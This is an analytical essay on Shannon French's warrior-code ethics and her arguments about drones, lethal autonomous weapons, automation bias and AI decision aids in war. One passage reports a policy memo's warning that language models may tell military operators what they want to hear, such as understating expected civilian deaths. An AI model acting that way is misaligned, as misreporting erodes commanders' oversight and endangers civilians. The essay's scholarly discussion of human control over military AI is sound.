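# Shannon E. French on Warrior Ethics and Autonomous Weapons

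## French's career, the warrior's code and killing at a distance

Shannon E. French is an American philosopher who works on military ethics. Her best-known book, *The Code of the Warrior*, first published in 2003, argues that soldiers need a warrior's code, a set of values that sets out whom they may kill, how they may do it, and what conduct is beneath them. French thinks the code is partly for the soldiers' own sake, because people who kill without limits damage themselves. She has since extended the argument to drones and artificial intelligence, and she holds that humans must make the decisions to kill.

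French finished a doctorate at Brown University in 1997 with a dissertation on what motivates ethical behavior, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*. The same year she joined the US Naval Academy in Annapolis, where she taught future Navy and Marine Corps officers for 11 years. In 2008 she moved to Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland. She designed and still directs its master's degree in military ethics, the first in the United States, according to the university's *Shannon French*. She also ran the university's Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence for 17 years, stepping down at the end of 2025.

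French does much of her work inside the defense world. She advises the Institute for Defense Analyses and RAND, two research organizations with close ties to the Pentagon, on ethical, legal and social questions. She has also led the ethics work or done research on projects funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced technology, and by the Office of Naval Research. When she objects to a weapon, officers are therefore hearing from someone who has taught people like them, not from an outside campaigner. Her next book, *Artificial Ethics*, is about how technology affects the ethics of individuals and organizations.

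French's talks show her turn toward artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. In May 2018 she spoke to military ethicists in Toledo, Spain, on "Code of the Robot: Military Virtues and Artificial Intelligence", an event listed in Case Western Reserve University's *Military Ethics*. In December 2019 she lectured at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on reconciling a warrior's code with automated systems. DARPA's *Dr. Shannon French* (2022) lists her at a session on the ethics of decision-making for autonomous systems. In a World Affairs episode on remote weapons and accountability (2023), she discussed how military ethics helps keep civilians and soldiers safe. AI and Faith's podcast episode *AI in Military Decision-Making and the Warrior Code* covered whether machines should make decisions in war and whether Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things" suits an army.

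The Inamori Center supported this work by helping pay for the master's program, finding research and teaching openings for its students and hosting a visiting scholar. In 2018 it also hosted the International Society for Military Ethics' North American conference. The center's list of military-ethics events and media includes a 2014 item on regulating emerging military technologies and a 2021 item on biased data and killer robots. From 2020 to 2022, French took part in "Warring with Machines", a Peace Research Institute Oslo project on military AI and virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from character.

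### What separates a warrior from a murderer

French used to open her Naval Academy course with a vocabulary test, which she describes in *The Warrior's Code* (French, 2001). The midshipmen had to decide whether "murderer", "killer", "fighter", "victor" or "conqueror" was a perfect synonym for "warrior". They consistently rejected all five, and some grew heated over "murderer". In their answers, they repeatedly mentioned rules, reasons and the kind of person a warrior fights.

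Warriors and murderers both take lives. Every society condemns murder, but a society at war trains some of its members to kill and expects them to come home as decent citizens. French argues that the difference must lie in which lives a person takes, and how, when and why. A code settles those matters before the fighting starts, so that some acts are unthinkable even in an emergency.

The first limit is distinction, the rule in the ethics and law of war that permits attacks on fighters and forbids attacks on civilians. It does not forbid every act that will kill civilians. French (2023) explains why by comparing two deaths in *The Warrior's Code Today*, the closing chapter of the book's second edition. In one, a man shoots a boy outside his school to hurt the boy's parents. In the other, a police officer shoots and kills a man carrying a bomb onto a school bus, and also hits a boy who has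 stepped between them.

French applies the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. It allows an act with a foreseeable bad result if four conditions hold: the act is good or neutral in itself, the bad result is not the means to the good one, the person aims only at the good, and the good matters at least as much as the harm. The officer's act meets these conditions because the boy's death did not help stop the bomber, and the officer would have prevented it if he could. The murderer's act fails because he used the boy's death as his means. A terrorist who kills civilians to frighten a government fails for the same reason, however just the cause.

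The Washington Times (2003), reviewing the first edition, called the contrast between warrior and terrorist Manichean and said it raised more questions than it answered about how the strong make war. The criticism is fair, because an air force can meet the four conditions in every strike and still kill a great many civilians. French's partial answer is that some targeting is so indiscriminate that it amounts to immoral negligence, whatever the attacker intended. How much care is enough remains a matter of judgment, which is one reason she wants trained humans to make the decision.

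### Why restraint protects the person who fights

Most arguments for fighting by the rules appeal to the interests of people other than the soldier. French (2017) reviews these arguments in *The Code of the Warrior*, an essay that began as a 2004 lecture at the US Air Force Academy. Restraint spares innocent people and may win decent treatment for one's own prisoners. It also keeps peace talks possible, since atrocities breed reprisals, and maintains public support at home and abroad.

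Apart from protecting the innocent, these reasons hold only in some circumstances. Some enemies will not reciprocate, and some governments would rather hide a crime than prevent it. Reciprocity is weakest when one side is far stronger, because the weaker side would give up its only chances of success by fighting fair. French therefore puts most weight on the harm that unrestrained killing does to the killer, which is a reason for restraint whoever the enemy is.

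French's evidence comes largely from Vietnam veterans. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay, who treated them, concluded that the most severe post-traumatic stress came from violence that also involved a betrayal of "what's right" by the veteran, his comrades or his commanders. Such damage is called moral injury, meaning lasting psychological harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. Dave Grossman, an Army officer who interviewed veterans about killing, found that men who had kept some respect for the Vietnamese seemed to be living better than men who still thought of them as less than animals.

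Interviews like these cannot show which way the causation runs, because a man whose life has gone well may find it easier to think kindly of old enemies. Shay's clinical experience lends French some support, since he regards restoring honor to the enemy as an essential step in recovery.

One story in the book shows this inner reason apart from the others. In 1989 French's father talked to a Second World War fighter pilot. Three German planes had attacked the pilot's group out of the sun, and a comrade, Jimmy Craig, bailed out. A German pilot shot Craig dead as he hung in his parachute. The pilot telling the story went after the German until he bailed out too, watched him float down, and killed him in the same way. When asked how it had felt, he first said that it felt good. Then he admitted that he had cried, and the memory had haunted him for more than forty years.

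No civilian died in that exchange, and the German had broken the rule first. If restraint were a bargain between enemies, his violation would have ended it. The avenger suffered anyway, and French concludes that a code cannot depend on how the other side behaves. In her example, nothing the Taliban might do releases a US Marine from the duty not to desecrate the dead. One man's memory, retold secondhand, is weak evidence of how often such harm occurs, but it illustrates the kind of harm she means.

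A code also has to be more than a list of prohibitions. Following the legal scholar Mark Osiel, French complains that modern militaries rely too much on rule-following and too little on role models and habit. In the warrior cultures she studies, fighters policed each other. A Roman legionary who fell asleep on watch, for example, could expect his own cohort to stone him to death.

Group pride can also weaken restraint. French gives the example of Heinrich Himmler, who taught SS killers to treat their own revulsion as a burden they bore for a great task. Honor restrains warriors only when their code has the right content, which for French includes protecting people who cannot fight back.

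The third edition of *The Code of the Warrior* (French, 2025), published in August, keeps this thesis. According to Bloomsbury's description, it updates the first and last chapters and adds a chapter on the Zulu leader Shaka that distinguishes a warrior from a strongman.

### Killing from far away

The pilot in the parachute story had wanted to see the German's eyes, but goggles hid them. In 2004, French was already worried about fighters who never see their victims at all. She told the Air Force cadets that people who drop bombs or launch missiles from planes, ships and submarines face their own moral risk because killing that way is so easy. Technology that separates people from the results of their actions, she said, "cheats them of the chance" to take in what they have done. She drew on the writer Michael Ignatieff, who warned after the Kosovo war that a side able to strike from afar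 with little danger to itself may stop noticing the harm war does.

French proposed a stricter code rather than a ban, starting with acknowledging that some of the "targets" on a screen are human beings. She pointed out that popes condemned the crossbow in the eleventh and twelfth centuries, and that early fighter pilots answered suspicions about their trade by modeling themselves on knights.

Armed drones make the problem more acute by removing the attacker's physical risk. In a 2021 discussion of books on drone war, including Neil Renic's *Asymmetric Killing*, The Intercept compared operators to judicial executioners who hand down death sentences without due process. One of French's midshipmen had written that a warrior fights an enemy who fights to kill him, a standard that a drone pilot on another continent hardly meets.

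The Lowy Institute's *Are drone pilots warriors* applies French's idea to drone pilots, arguing that those who cannot live up to the code risk looking dishonorable to their own comrades. The attitude has lasted. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Innocence & Impotence* (2026), a former CIA employee recalls colleagues, many of them veterans, deciding that "ace" was too grand a title for drone operators in Ukraine because their kills were too remote and their position too safe.

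French distinguishes warriors from murderers by whom they kill and why, which is a test of restraint rather than courage. A drone pilot who holds fire because a child has walked into view passes that test without having risked anything. But honor also makes people want to keep a code, so a service that doesn't recognize its drone crews as warriors weakens one of their reasons to follow the warrior's code.

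French returned to the subject in "Drones, Honor, and Fragmented Sovereignty", a 2018 chapter written with Victoria Sisk and Caroline Bass on how new technology affects the warrior's code. The chapter opens the part of Brunstetter and Holeindre's *The Ethics of War and Peace Revisited* on whether war needs new ethical frameworks. A reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly identified "the dehumanizing effects of drones" as a theme of that part and concluded from its chapters that the existing frameworks are inadequate.

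French takes the opposite view in her own book. She argues that the old questions about whom one may kill, where and why still apply to every new weapon, and she asks whether a technology makes moral decisions harder for the person using it. A Navy pilot who taught alongside her used to tell midshipmen about the best commander he ever had, who ended each mission briefing with "unless it doesn't look right". The commander was giving every pilot permission to judge the target for himself, and French is suspicious of any device that takes that permission away.

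Dehumanization, the habit of regarding an enemy as less than human, harms both victims and soldiers. Drawing on Grossman, French explains that abusive or euphemistic language makes it easier to kill, but soldiers who come to believe it often carry lasting trauma. She studied the subject with the psychologist Anthony Jack. Their 2015 chapter "Dehumanizing the Enemy" applies neuroscience to military ethics, and a 2018 chapter links dehumanization to preventing moral injury. They and several other colleagues also proposed a training program called Neuro-Ethics Training for Combat Operations.

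A screen can dehumanize a person, somewhat as an insult does, by reducing them to a blip, but it doesn't always. In 1968 the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson flew over the Vietnamese village of My Lai while American soldiers were massacring its inhabitants, and saw a soldier murder a boy. He landed, ordered his crew to take up firing positions against their fellow Americans, and got survivors out. Thompson, who later explained that he had a son the same age, felt empathy for the boy while still in the air. He intervened because he could see the boy and was free to act on what he saw.

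Drone crews can often see a good deal. *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*, a study of the pilots and sensor operators who fly the American MQ-9 Reaper, describes the aircraft's high-resolution sensors and long endurance, and uses the crews' own accounts to show how the work harms them. Blair and House, a Predator pilot and a counselor to drone crews, describe the harm to operators and recommend ways to reduce the job's moral and psychological hazards. Enemark, in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, treats possible injury to the operator as a ground for judging drone violence, alongside the usual principles of just war.

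This testimony fits French's 2004 claim that people who fight from a distance need the protection of a code as much as infantry do. It doesn't fit her other claim that remote killing feels like a game, because if it did, little about it would injure the crews.

The evidence about drone crews should be treated with caution. A commentary in War on the Rocks criticizes authors for basing whole books about these crews on a couple of interviews and memoirs. *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), which draws on long contact with crews from France, argues that much of the supposed remoteness is a myth. France stations its drone pilots in the theater of war, so the experience of Americans working a continent away may not apply to drone crews in general.

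### Would a machine spare the soldier?

If choosing who dies harms the person who chooses, letting a machine choose seems in some way merciful. Armed forces are also moving toward more machines and fewer people. Ferguson (2025) suggests that the United States may fight its first "true spectator war" this century, with most of its military resources unable to empathize with their human targets.

In the 2022 chapter *War and Technology*, French tests the idea of mercy on battlefield triage, a decision about which of the wounded to treat first, not about killing. The proposal is for an algorithm to help medics make these choices under time pressure. French builds on a 2018 paper by Sara Gaines, then a master's student at Case Western Reserve.

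Gaines starts from a medic's two loyalties, as a soldier under orders and as a caregiver. Sometimes the orders are to leave a casualty untreated, and obeying can cause moral injury. That injury undermines medics' trust in their own judgment, and when they hesitate, the next casualties suffer for longer. If a machine could make the worst of these choices for medics, it might reduce both the moral injury and the casualties' suffering.

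Gaines doubts that it would work, even with a system the medic believes to be accurate. She draws on research on survivor guilt, which can come from feeling that a different decision could or should have been made, even where no other option existed. A medic who follows the machine's ranking and watches someone die can have that feeling. Unless the medic fully agrees with the machine, the conflict between the medic's roles as soldier and caregiver remains. French adds that the machine creates another burden, since the medic may lie awake wondering whether they should have overridden it.

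The argument shows that medics could still suffer moral injury after handing over the decision, but not that the injury would be as common or as bad. Gaines was reasoning from studies of trauma, not from the experience of medics who had worked with such a system. Some medics might be relieved to share the decision. French's skepticism is a reasonable prediction that still needs testing.

Her second objection does not depend on the medic's feelings. French would not field a system that regularly underestimated the chances of patients of one race or sex, even if it made fewer mistakes overall than human medics, because the kind of error matters as well as the number. She illustrates this with her child's summer camp, which used facial recognition to find each family's photographs. The software flagged six pictures for her. Four were right, one showed a child who looked nothing like hers, and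 one contained no children. When French went through the collection herself, she found 61 pictures of her child.

After triage, French turns to lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The usual alternative is to keep a human in the loop, so that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. French insists on this for decisions about who lives and who dies, but she does not think approval alone is enough, because people who rely on machine advice can lose the habit of moral judgment. She and Lisa Lindsay have proposed that military AI should only offer options.

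Gaines's reasoning applies fairly strongly to LAWS. Even when a weapon is fully autonomous, people choose to send it and learn afterward whom it killed. French points out that troops can suffer moral injury from mistaken targeting and from wrong estimates of civilian harm. A soldier who launched the weapon could feel answerable for its mistakes despite never having had a chance to say that something looked wrong.

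## How machine advice weakens human judgment

French worries that a soldier kept in the loop won't use the chance to object. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe how this could happen. When a system delivers a verdict, the people around it stop looking for themselves and miss its mistakes. People who never have to judge also get worse at judging, so they are less likely to challenge the next verdict.

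In *War and Technology*, French gives an example of the judgment she wants to protect. In Somalia in 1992, a US Marine colonel named Michael Campbell had orders to destroy three enemy tanks on the edge of a poor civilian settlement. As his unit came into range, the enemy turrets turned toward it, and his crews begged for permission to fire first. Campbell refused, perhaps on instinct. Then the hatches opened and Somali children climbed out. They had been playing in tanks the enemy had abandoned overnight. French asks how much more pressure Campbell would have felt if a targeting system had also labeled the tanks as urgent military targets.

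### Evidence from the cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgment over one's own or other evidence, and to stop checking. It can lead a person to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission) or to follow the machine's advice even though other evidence contradicts it (an error of commission).

French and Lindsay draw their experimental evidence from flight simulators. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared 80 students, not pilots, doing a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a waypoint. The researchers told the students who had the computer that it could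 be wrong, but that the gauges and map were always right.

The computer failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the computer missed 41 percent of those six, while students without it missed 3 percent, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). These results match French and Lindsay's figures, which give the share of events noticed as 59 and 97 percent. The averages in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, also match French and Lindsay's figures. On six other occasions, the computer recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed the recommendation about two thirds of the time.

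Skitka also reports that the students with the computer did better overall, a result French and Lindsay leave out. They handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, against 84 for the others, because they did worse when the computer failed but better on the rest. An aid can therefore raise the average score while making people worse at catching one sort of mistake. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the mistake does. Missing a gauge in a simulator harms no one, but French is concerned with cases like a tank with children in it.

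On average, the students guessed that the computer announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent, so blind faith doesn't explain their behavior. Those who felt that the computer let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference. Neither did telling people they must verify the computer's advice, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each recommendation. Explaining automation bias in advance cut errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce errors of omission. These results suggest that requiring a second person's approval may not make a weapon safe.

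Professional pilots are susceptible too. Aviation Today describes trials in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. Afterward, the same pilots wrote that such a warning was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire.

The other experiment French and Lindsay cite is weaker evidence. In a NASA simulator, an electronic checklist that sensed the state of the aircraft suggested shutting down engine 1 because of fire damage, while the ordinary instruments showed that engine 2 was in worse condition. Three quarters of the crews with that checklist shut down engine 1, compared with one quarter of the crews using paper. Audio recordings showed that the crews with the electronic checklist discussed much less information before acting. Mosier, Palmer and Degani concluded in *Electronic Checklists* (1992) that making checklist procedures more automatic discourages crews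 from gathering information.

The sample was probably very small. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, tested two electronic checklists and a paper one with twelve airline crews in the same simulator. If the engine figures come from those crews, divided evenly among the three checklists, the gap between three quarters and one quarter is two crews.

### Cadets and clinicians

Newer experiments have had more mixed results. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee scans. AI help raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, but almost half of their remaining mistakes came from automation bias. Skitka's students also performed better overall with an aid, but made new errors because of it.

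For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 future officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets classified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. After most answers, they received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

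The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Among only the trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates are about 8 and 18 percent after adjusting for differences between the groups. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45 percent of trials. The cadets were more willing to switch when they had heard that the adviser was thoroughly tested, and it hardly mattered to them whether the adviser was a machine or a person.

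This is direct evidence against the idea that soldiers will simply defer to a computer. But the cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which encourages people to stick to their first judgment, whereas software that nominates targets gives its answer first. The experiment also took a median of 12 minutes and could not test errors of omission, so it can't show how alert the same cadets would be after months with a system that had rarely been wrong.

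Experience probably also affects how people respond to machine advice. French cites a study in which senior doctors mostly trusted their own judgment over an AI system's advice, while less experienced doctors tended to defer to the system. She thinks differences in rank and experience could reduce or worsen automation bias in the military.

### The USS Vincennes

In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to French and Lindsay, the ship's Aegis radar system misidentified the plane as an F-14 fighter. The airliner was broadcasting civilian signals, but none of the eighteen people in the command crew disagreed with the computer's identification, and they authorized it to fire.

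Kahn and colleagues give nearly the reverse account. They write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own wrong judgment. They use the case to show the danger of distrusting a machine. If they are right, the Vincennes is not an example of automation bias, and a crew that had deferred to Aegis would have let the airliner pass.

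The case still supports a narrower point about human approval, that a person in the loop can fail badly under stress. Eighteen people had evidence that the plane was civilian, and they fired anyway. On this account, the machine did not cause the failure, so the case gives some support to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom French and Lindsay criticize for arguing that fear and rage make humans unreliable in combat.

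Their second military example fits automation bias better. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles shot down two allied planes that the system had misidentified as Iraqi rockets. French and Lindsay take their account from Peter Singer's book *Wired for War*, in which the soldiers could veto the system but were unwilling to overrule what they saw as the computer's quicker and better judgment.

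### Mistakes that a person might not catch

Checking a machine is harder when its mistakes are unlike human ones. French describes an experiment in which the computer scientists Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it labeled the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background near the bottom of the picture. The researchers showed its results to graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Too many trusted the classifier until they learned what it was responding to.

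In another of French's examples, students at MIT manipulated colors and patterns so that Google's image-recognition software identified a turtle as a rifle. No human sentry would make that mistake, so a human supervisor may not think to look for it. An enemy could also cause such errors on purpose.

Other errors come from people, who choose the training data. French and Lindsay describe a 2016 beauty contest judged by a computer, which favored light-skinned contestants because its training photographs included too few people from minorities. They also cite Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for advising cancer doctors. It reportedly recommended treating a patient who already seemed to be bleeding severely with a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. According to internal documents, the cause was its training on hypothetical patients instead of real ones.

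A person checking a machine's advice may not catch its prejudice, since they may share it. French and Lindsay describe a video game in which players had to decide quickly whether to shoot people who were holding either a gun or something harmless. Players mistook unarmed Black people for armed ones more often than they did unarmed white people, and Black players showed about as much of this bias as white players. French and Lindsay use the experiment to explain how bias gets into software, but it also gives reason to doubt that a hurried operator would correct that bias.

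Some technical claims accompanying these examples are out of date. In 2022 French wrote that a child who has seen cartoon turtles can recognize a real one and that AI systems could not do this, but today's general-purpose models can. She also quoted the roboticist Noel Sharkey's remark that face recognition did not work on moving people in real time, which is no longer true.

French's broader forecast has also held up poorly. She said that AI was nowhere near a general intelligence resembling human thought, and that people were selling abilities it would not have for decades, if ever. Since then, general-purpose models have taken on long professional tasks without being trained for each one. French and Lindsay wondered whether advances in quantum computing might eventually make AI as flexible as the human mind, but the gains in flexibility so far have come on conventional chips.

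French also expected automated analysis to work poorly in the changing conditions of war. According to Kahn and colleagues, the US military reportedly made wide use of its Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision to help identify targets, in the war against Iran. The system gave commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Its wide use shows that commanders value this speed, but it doesn't show how often the system is wrong.

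The argument from automation bias applies even when AI performs well. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Users have little reason to keep checking a system that is nearly always right. Current models' ability to explain their answers in plain language doesn't necessarily help. Kahn and colleagues also cite research suggesting that explanations can encourage misplaced trust when they are simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI.

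Better AI changes what follows from the argument. French blames overtrust partly on hype, but when a machine is more accurate than its user, deferring to it will often be right, and ignoring it can also get people killed. Automation bias is a good reason to train people to keep checking and to design systems that help them do so. French needs her further arguments about kinds of error and responsibility to show that a human's judgment should prevail even over a more accurate machine.

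### Losing the habit of moral judgment

Ethical deskilling is the loss of moral judgment through lack of practice when machines take over decisions. French and Lindsay take the idea from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who builds on Aristotle's claim that moral virtue comes from habit. Many armed forces teach ethics this way, drilling recruits in courage, honor and discipline until these become part of their character. French and Lindsay compare virtues to muscles, which need exercise. A soldier who mostly watches a machine decide gets little practice, and may not notice when a faulty system drifts toward an illegal or unethical act.

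They think the soldier also loses something personal. Good character stays with people after they leave the service, so a military that gives its members no chance to develop it deprives them of a real benefit of serving. This extends French's older argument that a code protects the person who fights.

French and Lindsay's analogy is celestial navigation, the skill of finding a ship's position from the stars. The US Naval Academy dropped it as a requirement in the age of GPS, then restored it after hearing from the fleet. Sailors might need the skill if an enemy jams or hacks the satellites, and those who understand navigation are also more likely to notice when the electronics are wrong.

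The analogy with navigation is useful but incomplete. A navigator can check the GPS against a star sight, but an officer has no comparable instrument for checking whether a strike is right. The Academy also restored navigation skills with a course. Vallor, quoted in Hovd's *Tools of war and virtue* (2023), holds that people can acquire military virtues only in actual war, not in a classroom or even a simulator. If she is right, moral skill will be much harder to restore than navigation.

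Hovd, of the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks Vallor is wrong about this. He argues that most soldiers see too little combat for it to form their character, so they must bring most of their moral skill with them. His example is Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who intervened at My Lai. Thompson grew up in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, and he had been a Boy Scout and an active churchgoer. Hovd sees no reason why someone like Thompson could not supervise autonomous weapons well. He adds that if only combat taught military virtue, civilians would have no basis for overseeing an army.

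Hovd instead sees the danger in institutions. People can lose a skill without changing themselves if the setting that made it useful changes. In 1951 the National Basketball Association widened the lane in front of the basket, which made tall stars such as George Mikan less dominant. In war, cheap machines change the setting by changing the scale of what an army can do. In Hovd's example, the Obama administration defended drone strikes by arguing that nothing about the technology itself broke the laws of war. He objects that this argument leaves out scale, including the harm to civilians who live under loitering armed aircraft. A single operator may not see that harm, so Hovd expects ethical deskilling mainly among military leaders.

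Hovd's criticism of Vallor is persuasive, but it weakens French and Lindsay's argument less. They also believe that virtues carry over between military and civilian life, and their warning depends only on the weaker claim that people who stop making decisions get worse at making them. A person of good character can still be out of practice at spotting a bad target. Neither they nor Hovd cites any study that measured soldiers' moral judgment before and after they worked with AI, so it is unknown whether that judgment decays, or how fast.

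Opportunities to practice are shrinking. Kahn and colleagues report that with Maven, twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand support staff. They also share some of Hovd's concern about leaders. If troops trust a system more than its accuracy warrants because they are following standing procedures, they argue, the fault lies with senior commanders and not with an operator's automation bias.

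## AI as an option generator

French and Lindsay expect armed forces to use AI widely in making decisions, and they don't want to ban it. They propose using it as an option generator, which always offers several courses of action and never chooses among them. Soldiers keep practicing moral judgment because they still have to decide, and they have no single recommendation to defer to.

French and Lindsay only outline the design. The system would take in sensor data, the law of armed conflict, US military law, the mission's rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) and the commander's aims, from the current fight to overall strategy. It would lay out several courses of action with the pros and cons of each if there is time, and otherwise give short statements of fact and reminders of the rules. It could also point out fallacies, question assumptions and expose blind spots.

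They compare the AI's role to that of military chaplains, who advise commanders on ethics but are too few to reach every command. Commanders could also use the AI outside combat, for example to prevent corruption like the US Navy's "Fat Leonard" scandal.

French and Lindsay also say that the system must not make the decision, and that it must not present only one option, because a lone option would become "the voice of authority". They allow it to remind people of the law, but people must interpret the law themselves, so that a soldier can still judge a legal act to be wrong.

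The design is meant to counter three effects of combat stress. Tunnel vision keeps troops from thinking beyond the engagement in front of them, so they may solve one problem and cause a bigger one. To prevent this, the system would build the mission's wider aims into its options. A longer list of options corrects a false dilemma, the belief that only two choices exist. Sensory overload can paralyze people who have more information than they can process, and software could do some of the processing.

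A US Air Force trial in fall 2025, called DASH 3, supports the point about overload. AI tools and American, Canadian and British personnel planned responses to the same problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 percent. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), people and machines had received the same briefing, with about 20 pages of documents, but under pressure the people often forgot or misremembered it.

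The comparison favors the software because the organizers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put people under stress, and the company with the best tool had reformatted all the data beforehand. The scores also measured whether plans were tactically sound, not how many civilians they would endanger.

### The Haditha example

On November 19, 2005, US Marines in Haditha, Iraq, killed 24 unarmed civilians after a roadside bomb killed one of their own. French and Lindsay draw on Mitt Regan and Kevin Mullaney's analysis of a single minute of the incident. Regan and Mullaney concluded that the marines, in their emotional state, missed visual cues, such as a civilian car riding too high to be full of weapons and explosives.

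French and Lindsay imagine a system that scans the scene and reports, "Apparent civilian car detected. Not carrying a heavy load." They think a calm reminder would be even more valuable: "Likely civilians detected; current rules of engagement prohibit firing unless fired upon." The reminder would add that the system had detected no incoming fire.

The first message would have given the marines a fact they had missed, but it might not have been enough. A car without a heavy load can still carry armed men, and reading the car correctly would not necessarily have stopped the killings that followed.

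To support the idea of an AI reminder, French and Lindsay cite the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. In some variations, a rebellious peer or a second authority made volunteers less likely to obey. French and Lindsay say that just asking "Are you sure we should be doing this?" could awaken a volunteer's conscience, and they think an AI adviser could be that second voice.

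The analogy with Milgram's experiments fits Haditha poorly. Milgram's volunteers were obeying someone, whereas the marines, by French and Lindsay's own account, were too upset to notice what was in front of them. Software also cannot show that refusing is possible or share the consequences, as a rebelling peer does. If soldiers heeded the reminder because it came from a computer, they would be showing the same deference that French and Lindsay warn against.

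Current language models may also make poor dissenters. In the policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that such models can give operators the answers they want to hear. A model might, for instance, play down expected civilian deaths when an accurate figure would complicate the mission.

A narrower tool might do better than the adviser French and Lindsay propose. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, describe REASON, a US intelligence research program for software that evaluates and challenges analysts' conclusions. That is close to what French and Lindsay want, but confined to one task. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues also criticize the all-purpose "battle buddy", a chatbot that handles everything from intelligence to commanding drones. They worry that people will treat it as a companion and use it for jobs nobody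 has tested. The same worry applies to French and Lindsay's adviser, which they liken to Jiminy Cricket, because it would cover firefights, campaign strategy and Navy corruption.

The sample reminder also breaks two of French and Lindsay's rules, because it offers a single option and applies the rules of engagement to the facts on the marine's behalf. It states the rule and reports that the condition for firing hasn't been met, which leaves the marine only one conclusion, to hold fire. Few people would object to a machine that urged marines not to shoot civilians. But accepting such a machine means letting machines press for restraint and not for force, which is different from banning single options.

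### "59 percent" and "likely civilians"

French comes close to that principle when she criticizes a scenario by Daniel Eichler and Ronald Thompson. In it, an application warns a soldier that three men are a kilometer away and approaching. It estimates a 59 percent likelihood that they are hostile, based on their location, behavior and appearance. When the soldier clicks on the warning, the application offers three options: investigate further, pass the track to a drone, or coordinate a strike.

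Eichler and Thompson recognize that a soldier might treat 59 percent as proof and open fire, so they propose teaching troops more about statistics and algorithms. French thinks this doesn't address the main problem. In her view, a system may tell soldiers where the men are and what they are doing, but it should not label them hostile, even with a percentage attached, because that judgment belongs to the soldier.

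This application offers three options and leaves the decision to a person, so it complies with French and Lindsay's most prominent rules. French still objects to the description that comes before the options. The list itself is also flawed because it doesn't include leaving the men alone.

French's own message, "Likely civilians detected," fails the test she applies to Eichler and Thompson, because it is also a label, and a vaguer one. A soldier who reads "59 percent" can work out that there is a 41 percent chance the men are not hostile, while "likely" could mean 55 percent or 95.

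French wants systems to lean toward assuming that a person is a noncombatant, since their purpose should be to prevent wrongful deaths, and she holds that some errors are worse than others. If the software marks a civilian as hostile, he may be dead within seconds, but if it marks a combatant as a civilian, soldiers can often correct the mistake when he raises a weapon.

French also doubts the science behind hostility scores. She cites the psychologist Phil Rubin, who told Congress that attempts to detect hostile intent from fleeting facial expressions had no reliable basis. A precise percentage can hide how weak the evidence behind it is. But this weakness also means that such a system can't reliably identify harmless people.

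Leaning toward civilian status also has risks. If the system mistakes a suicide bomber for a civilian, soldiers may have no time to correct the error. French expects enemies to learn quickly how to fool any system that identifies fighters, and they could learn to pass as civilians. Soldiers used to civilian alerts might also take the lack of one as permission to fire. If the system then missed a civilian, they could make the same kind of error that Skitka's students made when their computer gave no alert, with far worse results.

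French's preference therefore justifies a lower threshold for warning about civilians than for warning about threats, but "likely civilians" is still not a neutral fact. To follow her principle, the system would report only what it had detected, such as a car riding high and no visible weapons. The marines at Haditha, in their emotional state, might not have drawn the right conclusion from such a report.

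### Who writes the menu

Offering several options doesn't guarantee a real choice. In Colonel Campbell's case in Somalia, a system could have proposed hitting the three tanks with missiles, tank fire or an airstrike. That list would have met the rule against single options, but every option on it would have killed the children inside. Automation bias can lead a commander to accept an assumption that all the options share, in this case that the tanks should be attacked.

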